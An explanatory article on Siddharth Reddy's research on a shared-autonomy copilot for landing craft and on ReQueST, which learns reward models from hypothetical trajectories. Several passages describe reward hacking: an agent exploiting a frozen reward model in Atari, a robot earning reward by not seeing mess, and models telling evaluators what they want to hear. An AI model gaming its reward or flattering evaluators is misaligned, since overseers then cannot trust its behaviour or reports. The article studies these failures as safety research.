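# Siddharth Reddy's Berkeley research on shared autonomy and learning human objectives (ReQueST)

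## Reddy's research and the two problems it addresses

Siddharth Reddy is a computer scientist who completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022. Much of Reddy's research there concerned how machines can infer what a person wants from that person's actions or judgements. One resulting method, from 2018, is a copilot program that adjusts an unskilled pilot's control inputs to help them land a simulated spacecraft or a real quadcopter in the right place. Another, ReQueST (short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), asks people to label computer-generated behaviour that no machine has carried out, so that a machine can learn what is unsafe without doing it first.

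In both Reddy's shared-autonomy copilot, which involves joysticks, and ReQueST, which involves labelling, only a person knows the objective. Reddy's project slides, *Learning Deep Sensorimotor Policies for Shared Autonomy*, describe the case of flying: the human pilot knows the intent but flies imperfectly, while the robot flies almost perfectly but doesn't know the intent. The copilot is meant to help someone whose actions are imperfect evidence of their goal, and ReQueST to learn what a person would forbid before it happens.

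### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with rewards

Both methods build on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses an office-cleaning robot as its running example. The learning system that picks the robot's movements is the agent, and the office is its environment. The state is the condition of the office and the robot at a given moment, including where the robot stands, which floors are dirty, and whether the mop is wet. The agent chooses an action, such as rolling forward or lowering the mop, and a new state follows. A reward function scores each step, perhaps with a point for every mess cleared and a large penalty for a broken vase. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and the agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy.

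The action with the best immediate reward is often the wrong one. Fetching a bucket clears no mess, yet it makes the next hour of cleaning possible. Q-values account for this. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the state, a is the action, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best policy doesn't need to plan further, because it can take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

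All of this requires a reward function, which somebody has to supply. This is easy for Go, because the rules define a win, but harder for everyday tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the designer would have to express success as a formula over the robot's sensor readings. Approximate formulas leave things out. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but would still have to account for the electrical sockets and the walls.

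Learning someone's objective is harder when it differs from another only in rare situations. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ReQueST, illustrates this with the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to divert a train from a track with several people on it to a track with one. A person who wants to minimise deaths and a person who refuses to cause a death by intervening will agree whenever one of the tracks is empty or the train is already heading for the smaller group. They disagree only in a case that almost never arises, so a record of ordinary situations cannot show which objective someone holds.

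Reward modelling is one response, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A neural network called the reward model learns from the user's feedback to predict the user's reward function, and the agent trains on those predictions. This separates learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

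Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly under the reward given or learned but is not what the user wants. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by closing its eyes. Agents can exploit learned rewards as well as hand-written ones. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. During training, the agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score fell sharply.

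Safe exploration is the problem of learning which states are unsafe without causing harm by visiting them. An agent that learns by trial and error has to try unfamiliar actions, and common exploration methods either choose actions at random or assume that untried ones will turn out well. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but not with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Engineers can sometimes program a robot to avoid a hazard, for instance by making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when the hazards are few and the designers can list them all in advance.

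### Learning from comparisons, and the limit of judging afterwards

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the best-known early demonstration of reward modelling with deep neural networks. As an agent acts in its environment, the software picks pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person says which clip is better. The software fits a reward model to these choices and trains the agent on the rewards the model predicts. The cycle then repeats with clips of the agent's new behaviour.

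The fitting step turns comparisons into numbers. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over the two clips, the model gives the probability that the person prefers the first as

exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

and training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the recorded choices. Chess ratings work in a similar way, with a gap in rating standing for a chance of winning.

The method required little human effort. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on simulated robotics tasks, although the agent had no access to the true reward. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward function. Atari games were harder. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, and results ranged from beating ordinary training to failing to clear the first level.

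The timing of feedback mattered as much as the quantity. When all the feedback came at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring, which produced endless identical rallies. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a plain-language account of the project, explains that this happens because the agent keeps exploring. The reward model then has to estimate rewards for situations on which it has had no feedback, and it can overestimate them. If feedback continues throughout training, a person can notice the odd behaviour and correct it.

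But a person can correct only what the agent has already done. That is harmless in an Atari game, but with the mop and the outlet, the first useful clip would be a recording of the accident. Leike and colleagues identified this weakness in 2018, calling such feedback "only reactive", and suggested that a generative model of the environment could create hypothetical scenarios for the user to judge instead. They were not confident that this would work, because a model has little data about states the agent has never visited, and the resulting videos might omit important details or make no sense to a human viewer. They thought descriptions in ordinary language might be more feasible. ReQueST is an attempt at their first suggestion, generating scenarios with a model.

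### From Berkeley to DeepMind and back

Reddy's doctoral advisers were Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine. The three first met in March 2017 at the Berkeley department's visit days, where Dragan and Levine proposed the project on shared autonomy, in which a person's input and a machine's assistance combine to reach the person's goal. Reddy was then new to both robotics and reinforcement learning. The copilot paper appeared in 2018, along with a paper on inferring what people believe about the machine they are steering.

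ReQueST came out of an internship at DeepMind. Reddy wrote it with Dragan, Levine, and DeepMind's Shane Legg and Jan Leike, who had both worked on the 2017 comparison loop and the 2018 reward modelling proposal. The paper dates from 2019 and was published in 2020.

Leike served on the committee for Reddy's doctoral thesis, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), and Reddy thanks both Leike and Legg in it as collaborators. The thesis has no chapter on ReQueST, probably because its three technical chapters all concern a person at the controls. Reddy's other work from the period has a similar theme. *ASHA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), which Reddy co-wrote, studied robot control from inputs as noisy as webcam images of a user's eyes. The *Siddharth Reddy* page of dblp, a computer-science bibliography, also lists a 2023 paper with Dragan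 and Levine on adaptive human-machine interfaces.

### Sensible actions, mistaken beliefs

A machine that infers goals from actions needs some account of why people act badly. Earlier work mostly assumed that people choose nearly the best action and that random noise explains the rest. Reddy objects that many errors are systematic. Someone who underestimates a vehicle's momentum will brake late every time, and a program that expects only random slips may conclude that this person wanted to stop further on. The thesis proposes instead that people act sensibly on mistaken beliefs. In a slightly simplified notation, the probability that a user takes action a is

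p(a) = Σₛ b(s) · exp Q(s, a) / Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′)

where b(s) is the probability that the user assigns to being in state s, the first sum runs over possible states, and the sum in the denominator runs over the available actions. Actions with higher Q-values are more likely, though never certain. A false belief can enter in two places. The user may misread the situation, which makes b wrong. Or the user may misjudge how the machine responds to the controls, which makes the Q-values wrong, since they depend on what the user expects each action to do.

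In his thesis, Reddy addresses misread situations with assistive state estimation, which changes what the user sees and leaves the user's actions alone. The assistant estimates the true state, predicts what the user would believe after each possible display, and shows the display that brings the user's belief closest to its own estimate. It makes that prediction with a model of the user's perception, built from past episodes. After each episode, it asks what the user was trying to do, then searches for the beliefs that would have made the user's actions reasonable.

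Reddy tested this on 12 people with Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down. Users tended to land at an unsafe angle, perhaps because a slight tilt is hard to notice until it is too late to correct. The assistant could change only the angle of a tilt indicator on the screen. It learned to exaggerate the tilt, by a different amount for each person, and the lander's average tilt fell significantly (p < .05). Because the assistant had to learn from unassisted play, everyone played ten unassisted rounds before ten assisted ones, so practice could account for some of the gain. But performance was roughly flat across the unassisted rounds and improved sharply once assistance began. Reddy acknowledges in the thesis that the study could not measure whether users' beliefs became more accurate.

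The second kind of mistake concerns dynamics, the way a machine moves in response to its controls. The thesis's algorithm takes recordings of people attempting tasks whose reward functions are known, and looks for the dynamics under which their actions would have been close to optimal. It needs several tasks because, with only one target, a belief that every button leads straight to it would explain any action the user took.

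Another study with 12 participants applied the idea to Lunar Lander, with nine landing sites, each a separate task. Of the seven settings that govern the game's physics, game speed mattered most, and the inferred speed was slower than the real one. People fired their thrusters as though the forces were weaker and the lander more sluggish than they really were. The assistant used the slower physics to infer where a user expected the lander to go next, then chose the action that would take it there under the real physics. With the assistant, users landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often (p < .0001 for both). This time Reddy varied the order of the assisted and unassisted rounds, so practice is a poor explanation for the improvement.

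Reddy takes the improvement as a sign that the inferred beliefs are accurate, but it seems to be weaker evidence than he suggests. The assistance also cut the lander's average speed by 30 percent, and a slower lander is easier for anyone to fly, whatever they believe about its physics. The users' unassisted play is better evidence, because slower physics explained it more closely than the real physics did.

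Both techniques also require knowing what people were trying to do in the training episodes. Otherwise, there is no way to tell from a strange action alone whether the person had a strange goal or a false belief. Reddy notes that the dynamics algorithm could in principle learn without known rewards, but that in practice this usually made the problem too difficult. The copilot avoids this difficulty because it doesn't model human error. Instead, it uses task rewards to learn when to depart from the pilot's input.

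## Shared autonomy: a copilot that adjusts a person's actions

Earlier shared autonomy methods usually guessed the user's goal and then helped them reach it. For instance, if someone's joystick movements point towards a cup rather than a plate, a robot arm can complete the reach by itself. To guess the goal, the agent needed in advance some combination of the machine's dynamics, a list of the user's possible goals, and a model of how a user with a given goal would act.

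In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine argue that a model of the dynamics, a list of possible goals and a model of the user's behaviour are often unavailable. Accurate dynamics can be harder to learn than the task itself. A fixed list of goals leaves out anything a user can recognise but not define, such as a good place to land. Users also make systematic mistakes, which can lead the agent to infer the wrong goal. Their copilot can work without any of the three. It learns by trial and error which actions work, relies on a judgement at the end of each attempt instead of a list of goals, and treats the user's input as another sensor reading whose meaning it has to learn.

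### What the copilot learns

At each moment, the copilot's neural network receives only the state of the environment and the user's current action. In Lunar Lander, the state is eight numbers covering the craft's position, speed and tilt, and whether its legs are touching the ground. The action combines a steering command (left, right or off) with a main engine setting (on or off). The landing site moves at random from round to round, and only the pilot can see the flags that mark it. But a pilot who steers left probably wants to land further left, and the network can learn to use that connection without representing a goal. The user's earlier actions also carry information about intent, but Reddy and his co-authors found that a copilot without memory worked better on their tasks.

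The reward function has two parts:

R = R_general + R_feedback

The designers write R_general in advance, and it stays the same regardless of the user's goal. In Lunar Lander it penalises speed and tilt. R_feedback depends on the user's private goal, so the copilot has no formula for it and can only observe its value. This value is usually one large reward or penalty at the end of an episode, which a user could give by pressing a button. Because R_general provides a signal at every step, the copilot can train in simulation before it assists a person.

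The network learns Q-values, which now depend on the user's input as well as the state. When an action earns reward r and leads to a new state and input s′, training moves that action's predicted Q-value towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. (The actual algorithm uses a second, less frequently updated copy of the network to value the next action.) Over many updates, the reward for a landing spreads back to the actions that led to it. This procedure, called Q-learning, can learn the value of the best actions while the agent is taking others, which leaves the copilot free to follow the user. The usual deep-learning version updates the network after every step, which can make the controls lag, so this copilot updates only between episodes.

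### How the copilot chooses an action

A copilot that always took the action with the highest Q-value would override the pilot whenever the two disagreed. People steer by watching what their inputs do, so if the craft stops responding, their inputs get worse and the copilot loses its only evidence of where they want to go.

The copilot therefore looks for the action most like the user's among those that are good enough. It first subtracts the lowest Q-value in the current state from all the others, giving adjusted values Q′. It then keeps every action a for which

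Q′(a) ≥ (1 − α) · Q′(best action)

and executes the one that matches the user's suggestion in the most components. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the copilot tolerates poor suggestions. The subtraction is there because Q-values can be negative. If the best action were worth −10 and α were 0.5, the cut-off without it would be −5, and no action would pass.

Suppose a lander is falling too fast and the pilot suggests steering left with the main engine off. The values here are invented:

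| Action (steering, engine) | Adjusted Q-value | Components matching the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| off, on | 10 | 0 |
| left, on | 8 | 1 |
| right, on | 5 | 0 |
| left, off | 2 | 2 |
| off, off | 1 | 1 |
| right, off | 0 | 1 |

With α at 0.6, the cut-off is 4. The three actions with the engine on pass, and the copilot executes (left, on), which keeps the pilot's steering and adds the missing thrust. With α at 0, only the best action passes, so the copilot executes (off, on) and discards the pilot's steering. With α at 0.9, the cut-off falls to 1 and the copilot executes the pilot's own action. With α at 1, every action passes and the copilot never intervenes.

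The rule compares actions only with each other, so rescaling the rewards doesn't change its decisions. Reddy and his coauthors wanted that property, but it also means the rule ignores how much is at stake. If the six Q-values ranged from 100 to 100.1 with the same relative spacing, the copilot would override the pilot just as readily, even though the choice of action would hardly matter.

### Tests with simulated pilots

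The first tests used simulated pilots, each flawed in a different way. The laggy pilot was an expert program that repeated its previous action 85 percent of the time. The noisy pilot was an expert program that took a random action 30 percent of the time. The sensor pilot only used the side thrusters to move towards the landing site and ignored gravity.

With the copilot, the laggy pilot's success rate rose from 15.0 to 28.7 percent and its crash rate fell from 75.0 to 18.6 percent. The noisy pilot improved by a similar amount. The sensor pilot still crashed in 65 percent of episodes and landed correctly in only 6 percent. An unimpaired expert succeeded 72 percent of the time, so the copilot was much better at preventing crashes than at producing landings. A low crash rate is also easier to achieve than it sounds. With no pilot, the copilot crashed in 16 percent of episodes and succeeded in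 under 3 percent, so most episodes ended without a crash or a successful landing.

Reddy and colleagues also tested a copilot that was given the possible landing sites and a model of how a competent pilot would fly to each one. It used Bayesian inference to estimate where the pilot was heading, raising the probability of a site whenever the pilot did what someone flying there would do. For the laggy pilot, this worked better than feeding in the raw action or using a separate network trained to predict the site from recorded inputs. The laggy pilot is a degraded expert, so the model of its behaviour was roughly right. The researchers recommend using such a model when one is available, which makes the version with the fewest assumptions a fallback.

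A further experiment trained copilots with one pilot and tested them with another. The table gives success rates over 100 episodes.

| Copilot trained with | Tested with no pilot | Sensor pilot | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Sensor pilot | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Laggy pilot | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Noisy pilot | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

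Reddy and his coauthors had expected each copilot to suit its own pilot best. That held only for the sensor pilot, which succeeded 46 percent of the time with its own copilot and at most 10 percent with any other. The laggy pilot did as well with the sensor pilot's copilot as with its own. The difference makes sense, because the sensor pilot's inputs point at the site, while the other two pilots are trying to fly. So the copilot can learn an unusual way of giving commands, but the table is poor evidence that it adapts to an individual's ordinary mistakes. The laggy pilot also did almost as well with a copilot that had trained alone, which supports first training the copilot without a person.

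### Tests with people

Twelve people, with an average age of 24, then played Lunar Lander. After 20 practice episodes, each flew 30 episodes alone and 30 with a copilot, in an order that varied between participants. The researchers first trained the copilot without a pilot, then fine-tuned it on each person's flights. They set α to 0.6 by judgement. They also strengthened the lander's legs because the standard game was too hard for people.

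Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot. Both differences were large relative to the variation between people (F(1, 11) = 165 for successes and 260 for crashes, p < 0.0001 for each). Assisted participants succeeded more often than the copilot flying alone, but they also crashed more often. A copilot that doesn't know where to land can avoid crashing by not landing, while a person trying to reach the flags takes more risks.

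The participants' ratings, in the appendix to Reddy's thesis, are more mixed. On a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, participants gave an average of 6.17 to the statement that the copilot helped avoid crashes, and 11 of the 12 preferred playing with it. But they were split on whether they could anticipate what it would do (an average of 4.17), and seven agreed that it was too aggressive and left them too little control.

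The second study used a real quadcopter. Four people each flew 20 episodes alone and 20 with a copilot, after two practice episodes. They had 30 seconds to land on a small pad with the drone's camera pointing at an assigned object, such as a red chair or a door. They could see only through that camera. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object to face. Pilots again succeeded more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it (F(1, 3) = 44 and 62, p < 0.01 for each). As before, assisted pilots succeeded more often than the copilot alone, but also crashed more often. Reddy and his coauthors call this evidence "mainly anecdotal" because the study had only four participants.

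A bigger problem with the quadcopter study is that the copilot never adjusted anyone's input. The researchers set α to 1 while the user was pressing a key and to 0 otherwise. At α = 1 the copilot executes the user's action exactly, so it steered only when the user was idle. Users typically turned the drone to face the object, then let go of the keys while the copilot flew to the pad. All four strongly agreed that the copilot helped them land on the pad, and they mostly disagreed that it helped point the camera (2.25). This division of labour is sensible, but a conventional autopilot that flies to a known position might have worked equally well, and the paper doesn't include that comparison.

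The evidence that the action rule helps people therefore comes from Lunar Lander. But in that game the researchers set α to 0 whenever the person pressed no key, so some of the benefit may come from moments when the copilot was flying alone.

The method allows users to choose private goals and judge the results themselves, but neither study tested this. The game or the experimenter assigned each target, and in the quadcopter study an experimenter judged the camera's direction by pressing a button.

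### Training without rewards or long practice

The copilot needs a reward signal and extensive trial and error. Copilots for simulated pilots trained for 236 to 800 episodes, far more than a participant's 30 assisted flights in Lunar Lander. Reddy's 2018 blog post, also titled *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, calls this a "major weakness". Training in simulation reduces the burden, but it requires a realistic simulator and a general reward that is informative without the user, and many real tasks have neither.

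In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) replaced the reward with examples of good behaviour. They used a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. Their copilot adds noise to the user's action and then uses the model to remove it, which pulls the action towards what an expert might do in that state. Adding a little noise preserves most of the user's intent, but with too much, the copilot's actions no longer depend on the user's and head for any goal that appeared in the examples.

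In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, this raised a laggy pilot's success rate from 21 to 75 percent. For 17 human participants, success rose from 2 to 32 percent, though they still crashed in 61 percent of assisted episodes. The game's controls differ from those in the 2018 study, so the figures don't show which copilot is better.

The method also requires examples that include whatever the user wants to do. Yoneda and colleagues still used a reward function to produce theirs, since they trained an expert with reinforcement learning, for three million steps in Lunar Lander. The approach is most useful where good recordings already exist.

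A user may also want to do a task that the copilot wasn't trained on. In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) object that methods like the 2018 copilot will treat a new task as a mistake and push the user back towards a familiar one. Their robot arm learns from repeated use instead. If someone opens the fridge every day, the arm learns to imitate their past movements, and a second network checks whether the current movements resemble any it has recorded. If they don't, the arm returns control to the user. In their studies, it matched existing methods on known tasks and outperformed them on new ones. The objection seems right for the 2018 copilot, which can handle a new landing site but would probably resist a pilot who wanted to hover.

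Some recent systems stay closer to the original design. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot copilot that, like the original, receives the state and the user's command, makes no explicit guess about the goal, and learns from a reward with a general part and a success part. It outputs a correction that is added to the command. According to the overview in *SAPS* (2026), the copilot trains in a digital copy of the workspace, with a program standing in for the person. This spares users the practice, but Yoneda and colleagues warn that a poor stand-in can produce a copilot that doesn't suit real people.

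Shared autonomy can also build on a robot model that someone else has trained. *Assistron* (2026) combines a user's commands with one that turns camera images and verbal instructions into movements. Users rated it quicker, easier and less work than a joystick, but trusted it less.

### Brain signals as the user's input

In later research, including the ASHA study, Reddy worked with inputs much noisier than a keyboard's. In his thesis, he calls brain–computer interfaces the most promising next step, since people who have lost movement could gain the most from a copilot that interprets unreliable commands.

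Engineers at UCLA have since built such a system. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports tests with four people, one paralysed from the waist down, who wore caps that recorded their brains' electrical activity. All four moved a cursor and a robot arm significantly faster with AI assistance. The paralysed participant used the arm to move four blocks in about six and a half minutes, a task he could not complete without the AI. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that he succeeded at that task 93 percent of the time and reached cursor targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot.

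He did worse in a stricter test, described in the supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). In each attempt, he had to move a single block with at most 40 seconds of movement, and he could not try again after putting it down. He succeeded in none of 32 attempts alone and in 10 of 32 with the copilot.

The cursor copilot was trained by reinforcement learning over 1.2 million steps. The arm copilot needs to know the possible goals, an assumption that the method in the 2018 paper was meant to remove. A camera finds the blocks and marked targets, and the arm automatically picks up or places a block when it comes within about 2.5 centimetres of a block or target. With signals this weak, using a short list of goals is probably worth the loss of flexibility.

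### What assistance does to the user's skill

The 2018 paper measures how well people perform with help but doesn't settle how they change in response to it. All 12 Lunar Lander participants agreed that they played differently with the copilot. In *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues argue that assistance can erode skill because users can't tell which successes were their own.

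Their alternative estimates, for each state, how much better the user would do with help than without it. A small gap means the situation is either too easy or too hard to learn from. The assistant steers the user towards states with a large gap and intervenes less there. In Lunar Lander, simulated students trained with this method flew better unassisted than those trained with the 2018 copilot, and about as well when assisted.

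Srivastava and colleagues then tested 60 people on simulated racing and parking. With their method, people's unassisted skill improved up to seven times as much as with a standard method that blends the user's and the expert's actions, and they had half as many collisions as people who practised alone. The human studies didn't include the 2018 copilot, so its effect on how well people fly unassisted is still unknown.

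## ReQueST: learning a reward model from imagined behaviour

ReQueST is for tasks where even one failure may be unacceptable, such as driving a robot near a ditch. A copilot in training, by contrast, can crash a simulated lander hundreds of times without harm. At the start, a ReQueST agent doesn't know how its environment works or which states are unsafe. The user can recognise unsafe states, and the agent can learn about them only from the user's feedback.

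*Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) divides the method into two phases. In the first, the software uses a learned model to generate hypothetical trajectories, which no agent carries out. The user judges them, and the software trains a reward model on the judgements. An agent starts acting in the environment only in the second phase, once the user is satisfied with the reward model.

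### From recorded data to a working agent

ReQueST first learns how the environment behaves by training on recorded trajectories. These can come from random actions or an expert's safe demonstrations, and they don't need to include rewards. A generative model learns to produce plausible starting states, and a dynamics model learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. When the states are images, one network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and another predicts how the list will change. A decoder turns the predicted numbers back into images the user can watch.

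These models also assign a probability to any trajectory τ:

p(τ) = p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and each later factor is the probability that an action leads from one state to the next.

The software then constructs a query, meaning a trajectory for the user to label. It looks for the trajectory that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

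where J is an acquisition function, a formula that scores how useful a possible query would be. Instead of picking from a stock of recorded clips, the software builds the trajectory from scratch, adjusting it repeatedly in whichever direction raises the total.

The parameter λ ≥ 0 sets the trade-off between informative queries and realistic ones. Suppose trajectory A has a usefulness score of 5 and a log-probability of −20, while trajectory B has 3 and −4. At λ = 0.1, the search prefers A because its combined score is 3 and B's is 2.6. At λ = 0.5, it prefers B because A's score falls to −5 and B's only to 1. At λ = 0, the search ignores the dynamics and could produce a trajectory in which a car jumps from one side of the track to the other. If λ is very large, the user sees only typical behaviour, and the queries may reveal nothing about the rare cases that matter.

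The user labels each step of the query as good, neutral or unsafe. These labels show directly which moment made a clip worse, whereas the software has to infer this from whole-clip comparisons like those in the 2017 preference loop. However, labelling each step requires more judgements per clip.

The reward model is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that all learn from the same user's labels. Each network is a classifier that gives a probability for each of the three labels, and the software averages these probabilities. It then converts them into a reward, using fixed values that Reddy and colleagues set at 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. If the averages for a step are 0.6 good, 0.3 neutral and 0.1 unsafe, the expected reward is

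0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.4

The step is probably good, but it scores worse than one that is certainly neutral. With these values, a step has a positive reward only if "good" is more than ten times as likely as "unsafe".

Even so, enough good steps can outweigh an unsafe one. A plan with eleven good steps and one unsafe step scores 1, which beats a plan of twelve neutral steps. Leike and colleagues raised this problem with penalties in 2018 and suggested learning constraints that block dangerous actions outright. But the user then has to understand which actions can lead to harm, whereas in ReQueST they only have to recognise harm when they see it.

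After each set of labels, the software retrains the ensemble and constructs new queries, continuing until the user is satisfied. The agent then acts by model predictive control. It uses the dynamics model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead, chooses the sequence with the highest predicted reward, takes the first action and plans again from the new state. Unlike the copilot's Q-learning, which has to try bad actions to discover their results, a planning agent can predict that a route leads into a ditch and reject it.

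### Choosing what to ask

Ideally, J would measure the value of information, which here means how much better the agent would serve the user after learning the user's answer. Reddy and colleagues explain that computing this is intractable. If a query has ten steps, with three possible labels per step, the user could answer in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways. For each answer, the software would have to retrain the reward model, work out how an agent would behave under it and estimate how much better that behaviour was. It would have to repeat this for every trajectory it considered.

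ReQueST uses four simpler acquisition functions instead. The first favours uncertainty, measured by how much the classifiers disagree. For each step, it takes the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each classifier's prediction and the ensemble's average. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

To keep the arithmetic short, take two classifiers and only two labels. If the first predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5). The first classifier's divergence from it is

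0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

The second classifier has the same divergence by symmetry, so the disagreement is about 0.37 nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. If both classifiers predict (0.5, 0.5), the average prediction is the same but the disagreement is 0. In the first case, the labels so far support two conflicting conclusions, and another label could help show which is right. In the second case, both classifiers give the two possible labels equal probability, perhaps because the user labels such steps inconsistently, and another label would probably add little information.

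But classifiers can also agree and be wrong, so the second acquisition function selects the trajectory with the highest predicted reward, which a planning agent would try to carry out. If that trajectory is bad, the user has caught reward hacking before any agent could do it. These queries also preview the agent's behaviour, which helps the user decide when to stop.

The third acquisition function favours trajectories with the lowest predicted reward. It adds unsafe states to the training data, where they might otherwise be rare, and can reveal harmless behaviour that the reward model wrongly treats as dangerous. The fourth favours novel trajectories, unlike those the user has already labelled, whatever their predicted reward. This helps in regions where all the classifiers make confident predictions despite having no training data there.

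Leike and Reddy illustrate the four kinds of trajectory in Car Racing, a video game in which the agent should stay on the road and off the grass. With a fully trained reward model, the car in the most uncertain trajectory drove to the edge of the road and slowed down. In the highest-reward trajectory it followed the road round a bend, in the lowest-reward one it drove onto the grass as quickly as it could, and in the most novel one it stayed still.

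### How the queries change in a simple navigation task

In the clearest illustration, the agent moves a point around a square. The state is the point's position, with (0, 0) at the lower left and (1, 1) at the upper right. The agent should reach a circular goal region near the lower left corner and avoid a circular trap near the upper right. A simulated user, programmed with both regions, supplies the labels.

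The agent starts at (0, 0), close to the goal, in the training environment, but at (1, 1), close to the trap, in the test environment. A method that learns from the agent's own behaviour will probably never collect data about the trap, because the agent reaches the goal almost at once during training and has no reason to explore further. Its reward model then has to extrapolate to the area around the trap.

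ReQueST's reward model is also wrong early in training. It predicts high rewards in the upper right corner, so the software constructs trajectories that go there. The simulated user's labels show that the corner contains a trap and no goal, and the predictions change. Later queries concentrate around the edges of the goal and the trap. This is a sensible use of the user's time, because by then the middle of each region is easy to classify and the remaining errors are about where each region ends.

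The task suits ReQueST because movement is simple. A model that has learned how the point moves in one part of the square can probably predict how it moves in another. Prediction is harder for a kitchen robot, because knowing how a mop slides across a floor reveals little about what happens when the mop touches an electrical outlet.

### What the safety claim covers

The user can label unsafe states without anyone visiting them, because every query is hypothetical. The dynamics model still needs data from the environment, though, and collecting those data can be dangerous. Leike and Reddy give random trajectories as one possible source, but a robot that moves at random may well drive into a ditch.

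Safe expert demonstrations avoid this danger, but if the expert never goes near the ditch, the model has little basis for predicting what happens there. It might generate a trajectory in which the robot rolls across the gap unharmed, which a user could reasonably label as good. The agent would then plan with the same mistaken model, so neither its predicted states nor its predicted rewards would indicate the danger.

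The problem is less serious when people can see the danger before harm occurs. A person who sees a robot's wheels at the edge of a ditch can label the step unsafe without an accurate simulation of the fall. So the dynamics model may only need to be accurate up to the point where a person would recognise the danger. ReQueST seems less likely to help with hazards that look harmless until someone touches them.

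### How ReQueST changes reward modelling

ReQueST is a form of reward modelling, but it changes the source of the behaviour that the user judges. In the 2017 preference loop, that behaviour came from an agent acting in its environment.

Most of ReQueST's components appear in the 2018 agenda, where Leike and colleagues wrote that an agent must learn about unsafe states "without visiting them". They discussed hypothetical scenarios, agents that plan with a learned model, and ensembles whose uncertainty could guide requests for feedback. They also proposed training agents to find weaknesses in the reward model for the user to review, but warned that this might require more feedback than people could provide. ReQueST combines these ideas in a single procedure, where the highest-reward queries serve the same purpose as the agents trained to find weaknesses.

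ReQueST departs from the agenda in one respect, because it finishes the reward model before deployment, whereas Leike and colleagues favoured feedback that continues while the agent trains. The queries are meant to expose reward hacking in advance, but they can expose only behaviour that the dynamics model can represent and that the search finds. An agent that meets something outside that model could still exploit a reward error that the user never saw. The method does not rule out collecting more feedback after deployment, which seems a sensible precaution.

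Better queries don't help if the user cannot judge what they are shown. For such cases, the 2018 agenda proposes recursive reward modelling, in which people first train agents on simpler tasks and then use them to help evaluate a more capable agent. In one example, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess character development. Each of those tasks is easier than writing the novel, and people can train the helper agents with ordinary reward modelling.

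OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* also names recursive reward modelling as a way to overcome the limits of human evaluation, and warns that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Recursive reward modelling complements ReQueST because it helps the user understand behaviour, while ReQueST decides which behaviour to show them. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes by the assistants that help the user would add up from one stage to the next.

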